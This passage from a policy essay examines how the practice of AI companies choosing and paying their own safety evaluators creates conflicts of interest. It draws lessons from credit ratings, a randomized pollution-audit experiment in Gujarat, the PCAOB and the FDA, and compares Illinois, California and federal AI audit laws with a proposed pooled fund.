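Bak-Coleman's larger objection is that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. The comparison helps in judging whether the public will trust the evaluators, which is partly his point. It is less helpful in judging their accuracy, because a diagram of connections uses the same kind of line for a former adviser and a main donor. METR also contradicted Anthropic on whether Anthropic's models might have crossed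 a warning threshold, despite the connections he describes.

Some of those connections reflect shared beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks over their close ties to effective altruism. METR's mission statement says that humanity could lose control of AI systems, a fear that many of Anthropic's safety staff share. An evaluator with no shares, no friends at the company and no wish to change jobs might still agree with those staff about which dangers to look for and which people to trust. Recusal can't solve this without excluding people for their opinions. It would be better for companies to admit several evaluators with different views and let them publish their disagreements, as the forum's letter proposes. That would work best if at least one evaluator doubted that loss of control was the main danger, and another doubted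 that Anthropic was more careful than its competitors.

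## Separating who pays from who evaluates

Even if an evaluator has strict rules, the company it evaluates can usually hire someone else next time. An arrangement in which the party being assessed chooses and pays its assessor is usually called issuer-pays, after the companies and banks that issue bonds and pay agencies to rate them.

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one AI company, with a 90 percent chance of renewal after a favourable report and a 50 percent chance after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report then lowers its expected income for the next year by $800,000, from $1.8 million to $1 million. This incentive exists even if nobody threatens the evaluator, and a rule against fees that depend on the result, like Apollo Research's, does not remove it. If a third party assigns next year's work regardless of the findings, the evaluator expects the same income either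 way.

Letting companies choose their evaluators can distort the outcome even when evaluators don't care about renewal. Suppose honest evaluators disagree about a borderline model, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of approving it. A company that can consult three of them privately and publish one report has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one that approves.

### Credit ratings

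The best-known failure of issuer-pays is the rating of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents this failure as its main warning for AI. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that couldn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could try another. Investors relied on the ratings, and the securities collapsed when house prices fell. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

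The collapse alone can't show how much of this was due to who paid, because the agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. An earlier change in the market provides better evidence. Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap closed once Standard & Poor's began charging them too.

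In 2010 the US Senate voted for a system in which a board would assign agencies to rate these securities. The final law sent the idea to the securities regulator for study, and issuers still generally choose and pay their agencies.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution audits in India provide the strongest evidence that a different arrangement can work. The state of Gujarat required many factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

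In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly. Independent technical staff then revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. They reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good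 ones.

The factories' actual emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator mainly reserved its severe penalties for them. The average effect was modest but valuable, since the experiment changed only the auditing and not the pollution limits or the penalties.

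Random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements all began together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Any one of them might have produced most of the effect, or none might have worked alone. The accuracy bonus was added a year later, which allows a comparison over time, but auditors might also have changed their behaviour as they gained experience of the checks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a government would get the same result by adopting only the central pool.

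AI evaluations are also harder to check than smoke measurements, because two competent teams may define deception differently, while a second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. The nearest equivalent to remeasuring a chimney would be to have another evaluator repeat a random sample of tests on the same version of a model, or to give evaluators some models with planted faults.

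### Fees, inspectors and joint funding

Several institutions separate payment from judgement to some degree. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals, inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. The law requires listed companies and securities dealers to pay its fees, and the US securities regulator approves its budget. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the compulsory fee makes only the inspector independent. In this respect, the PCAOB resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat more than the random assignment.

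Inspectors can be compromised too. Former employees of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, who had joined the accounting firm KPMG helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A body that inspected AI evaluators would face a similar danger if its staff hoped to work for them.

The law that created the PCAOB also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they assess. Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Such a rule would matter for Accenture because it also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models.

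Drug review separates the two roles more completely. Manufacturers have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and the fee for a typical new drug application is now more than $4 million. FDA staff review the evidence, and a company that dislikes their decision can't take its application to another American regulator.

Critics object that these fees supply well over half of the FDA's budget for reviewing drugs, and that the law authorising them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for the agency's decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and faster decisions help patients who need a new drug. Still, any AI fund would face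 a similar risk, because companies that can't choose their evaluator could influence the whole system if they negotiate its budget and timetable every few years.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is closer to a research funder. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund it. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two major studies that had linked fine particles to early death. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them, even though the finding supported stricter rules for the institute's sponsors. Having opposed sponsors probably helps, because a result that looks slanted towards one will draw complaints from the other. An AI fund supported only by developers would lack that protection.

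### What the AI proposals would change

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a profession of outside auditors with access to companies' confidential information. It calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships, for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. It also calls for a nonprofit like the PCAOB to serve as an "auditor of auditors". It is less definite about payment, recommending that the field "urgently" explore alternatives to having the audited company pay. Several of its many authors work for organisations that could sell such audits, including Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for them, though the disclosure rules would also bind their employers.

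Kalkar and colleagues propose a detailed alternative for what they call independent verification organisations. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees from companies, assign the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't choose a replacement.

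The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so the scheme guards against both understating and exaggerating risks. The fund would also set aside a reserve for repeating evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. This is close to the package tested in the Gujarat experiment, but without the bonus for accuracy. An evaluator's past quality reviews would still affect its chances of getting more work.

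Two of the paper's four authors belong to Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems. They argue for extending evaluation from frontier AI companies to businesses that use AI, which would greatly enlarge the market for evaluations. The argument may still be right, since a hospital or a school can misuse a model that passed all its developer's tests.

### What the laws require

None of the main American laws or bills adopts a pooled fund.

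| Law or proposal | Status | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, every year | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | No | The developer | The developer may pay market rates |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Yes, for large developers | The developer; the largest must also use a licensed organisation | The developer |
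| Pooled fund of Kalkar and colleagues | Proposal | Yes, where the risk justifies it | The fund's administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results.

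These rules stop a developer from hiring a firm it partly owns or paying a bonus for approval. They don't stop it from replacing a critical auditor the following year, so the $800,000 incentive in the earlier example would be legal. The act's definitions also don't specify what counts as a "financial interest". An audit firm that owned Anthropic shares would presumably be ineligible, but it is less clear whether a firm whose employees or main donor owned them would be. The audit report must list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved, which will at least show how auditors interpret the rule.

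The audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with the act, including its duty to publish and follow a safety plan. It does not assess whether the plan is good enough. Developers must publish the report within 30 days, but they may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, is voluntary. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote it, describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating verification organisations. These organisations must be free of the assessed company's control and must report funding changes that affect their independence. The agency's working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies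 will help write the criteria for their own evaluators.

An early version of the bill would have created a legal presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This would have given companies a much stronger reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence but need not accept it as conclusive.

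*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) announced the federal FRONTIER Act, sometimes called the FRONTIER AI Act, on July 23. The bill was pending before a House committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and no AI bill had reached the House floor as of September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The companies instead signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

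The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire a compliance auditor every year, under conflict rules almost identical to those in Illinois. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether their precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could license only organisations that had shown their independence from the AI industry.

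The bill has two useful protections that the Illinois law lacks. Verification organisations would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer couldn't hide an unfavourable one. They could also lose their licences if they approved precautions that proved inadequate. But if a lenient report raised the chance of losing a licence by one percentage point, and the licence was worth $20 million in future fees, the expected loss would be $200,000, a quarter of what candour costs in the earlier example. The penalty would therefore deter only leniency that was likely to be discovered.

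Licensed organisations would also be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. Few would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but immunity removes another reason to be careful. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that it still needs truly independent verification. Congress would at least get a yearly report on whether the evaluators were independent. The bill would also override closely related state laws, including the Illinois act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It could therefore replace the state audit with a federal one that still lets the developer choose the auditor.

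### Too few evaluators, political control and cost

Assigning evaluators works only if there are enough of them. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and say it overlaps heavily with frontier companies' own staff. If only four organisations could assess OpenAI and two had to recuse themselves, an administrator would have to choose between the other two. Both would know that they would soon assess OpenAI again, and that the company's cooperation would make that assessment easier. Random assignment also can't produce a range of opinions if the evaluators all think alike.

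This is a good reason to introduce assignment gradually, but not to let companies choose their evaluators, since they would be picking from the same small pool. The FRONTIER Act would delay its verification requirement until a year after the government first licensed an organisation with the capacity to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues would let specialists work under a lead evaluator and would use part of the fund to train newcomers. Steady income from compulsory fees would also attract more firms.

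Political control is a more serious objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would grant and revoke licences. An administration could reject evaluators who issued safety warnings it considered a hoax, or evaluators who doubted dangers it took seriously, and present the decision as a judgement about independence. The PCAOB shows that a separate legal status offers only limited protection. The securities regulator dismissed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board, although the Senate dropped the provision.

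Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body does not have to be part of the government, and cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. A nonprofit would be harder for a president to control but easier for the industry to influence. A sensible compromise would give board members fixed, overlapping terms, ban payments to them from AI companies and set the fees by a formula written into law. Evaluators who lose a licence should be able to appeal to a court. A determined Congress could still interfere, but politicians would have to act openly.

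The cost to small developers is easier to manage. A $2 million annual audit would cost at most 0.4 percent of the revenue of any company the Illinois law covers. The FRONTIER Act's audit rule applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so three such audits would cost at most 0.6 percent of that spending. Cost would become a problem if governments extended evaluation to every business that uses AI. A school software company with $2 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of it on a $200,000 assessment. Fees that rise with a company's size, which Kalkar and colleagues recommend, would help, as would exempting low-risk uses.

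### Paying for open-ended research

Even with a fully independent auditor, nobody can commission an audit of a danger that researchers haven't yet recognised. A study of why models become deceptive may also take years without producing a verdict on any product. Research that looks for unknown dangers or studies the causes of deception therefore needs funding that doesn't depend on a developer's interest.

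Companies can give money to a public body and let it choose the recipients, as OpenAI did with its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) grant to the British government's Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money supports projects the fund had already vetted and does not influence the selection. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the fund, so the Alignment Project could survive without OpenAI's money.

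As OpenAI describes it, this is a good example of arm's-length funding, because a researcher who criticised the company would not risk displeasing an OpenAI grant manager. But the contribution was voluntary, and OpenAI could decline to give again if it disliked the results. OpenAI also knew what kind of research it was supporting, and most of the fund's subjects, which include complexity theory, economics and cryptography, are unlikely to produce findings that soon damage a particular product's reputation. A compulsory levy would prevent the company from withholding the next payment, and would also collect money from competitors that prefer not to contribute.

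Governments can also fund grants from general taxation. The panels awarding them should give little weight to how many papers an applicant has published with company money, so that they don't reinforce the industry's choices. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a public funder that rewarded productivity made the bias worse. Grants of five years or more would give researchers time to study an unpopular question before they had to apply again.

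An endowment offers longer protection. A $1 billion fund that spent 4 percent a year could give away $40 million annually without asking its donors for more. The trust that Meta set up for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had too little capital to do this. Meta's first payment of $130 million was meant to last six years, or about $22 million a year, and the board now relies on top-ups from the company. A permanent fund paying the same amount at 4 percent would have needed about $540 million. AI companies could afford endowments on that scale, but the trustees would have to sell any donated shares promptly, or the fund's income would still depend on the companies studied by the researchers it funds.

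Shared computing power would help researchers who have grants but can't afford large experiments. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, pools computing from government agencies and companies, and academics apply to the programme instead of asking a company directly. They can use it to run models with downloadable weights and to repeat each other's experiments. The programme can't give them access to a closed model's training records, so public computing can complement legal rights of access but not replace them.
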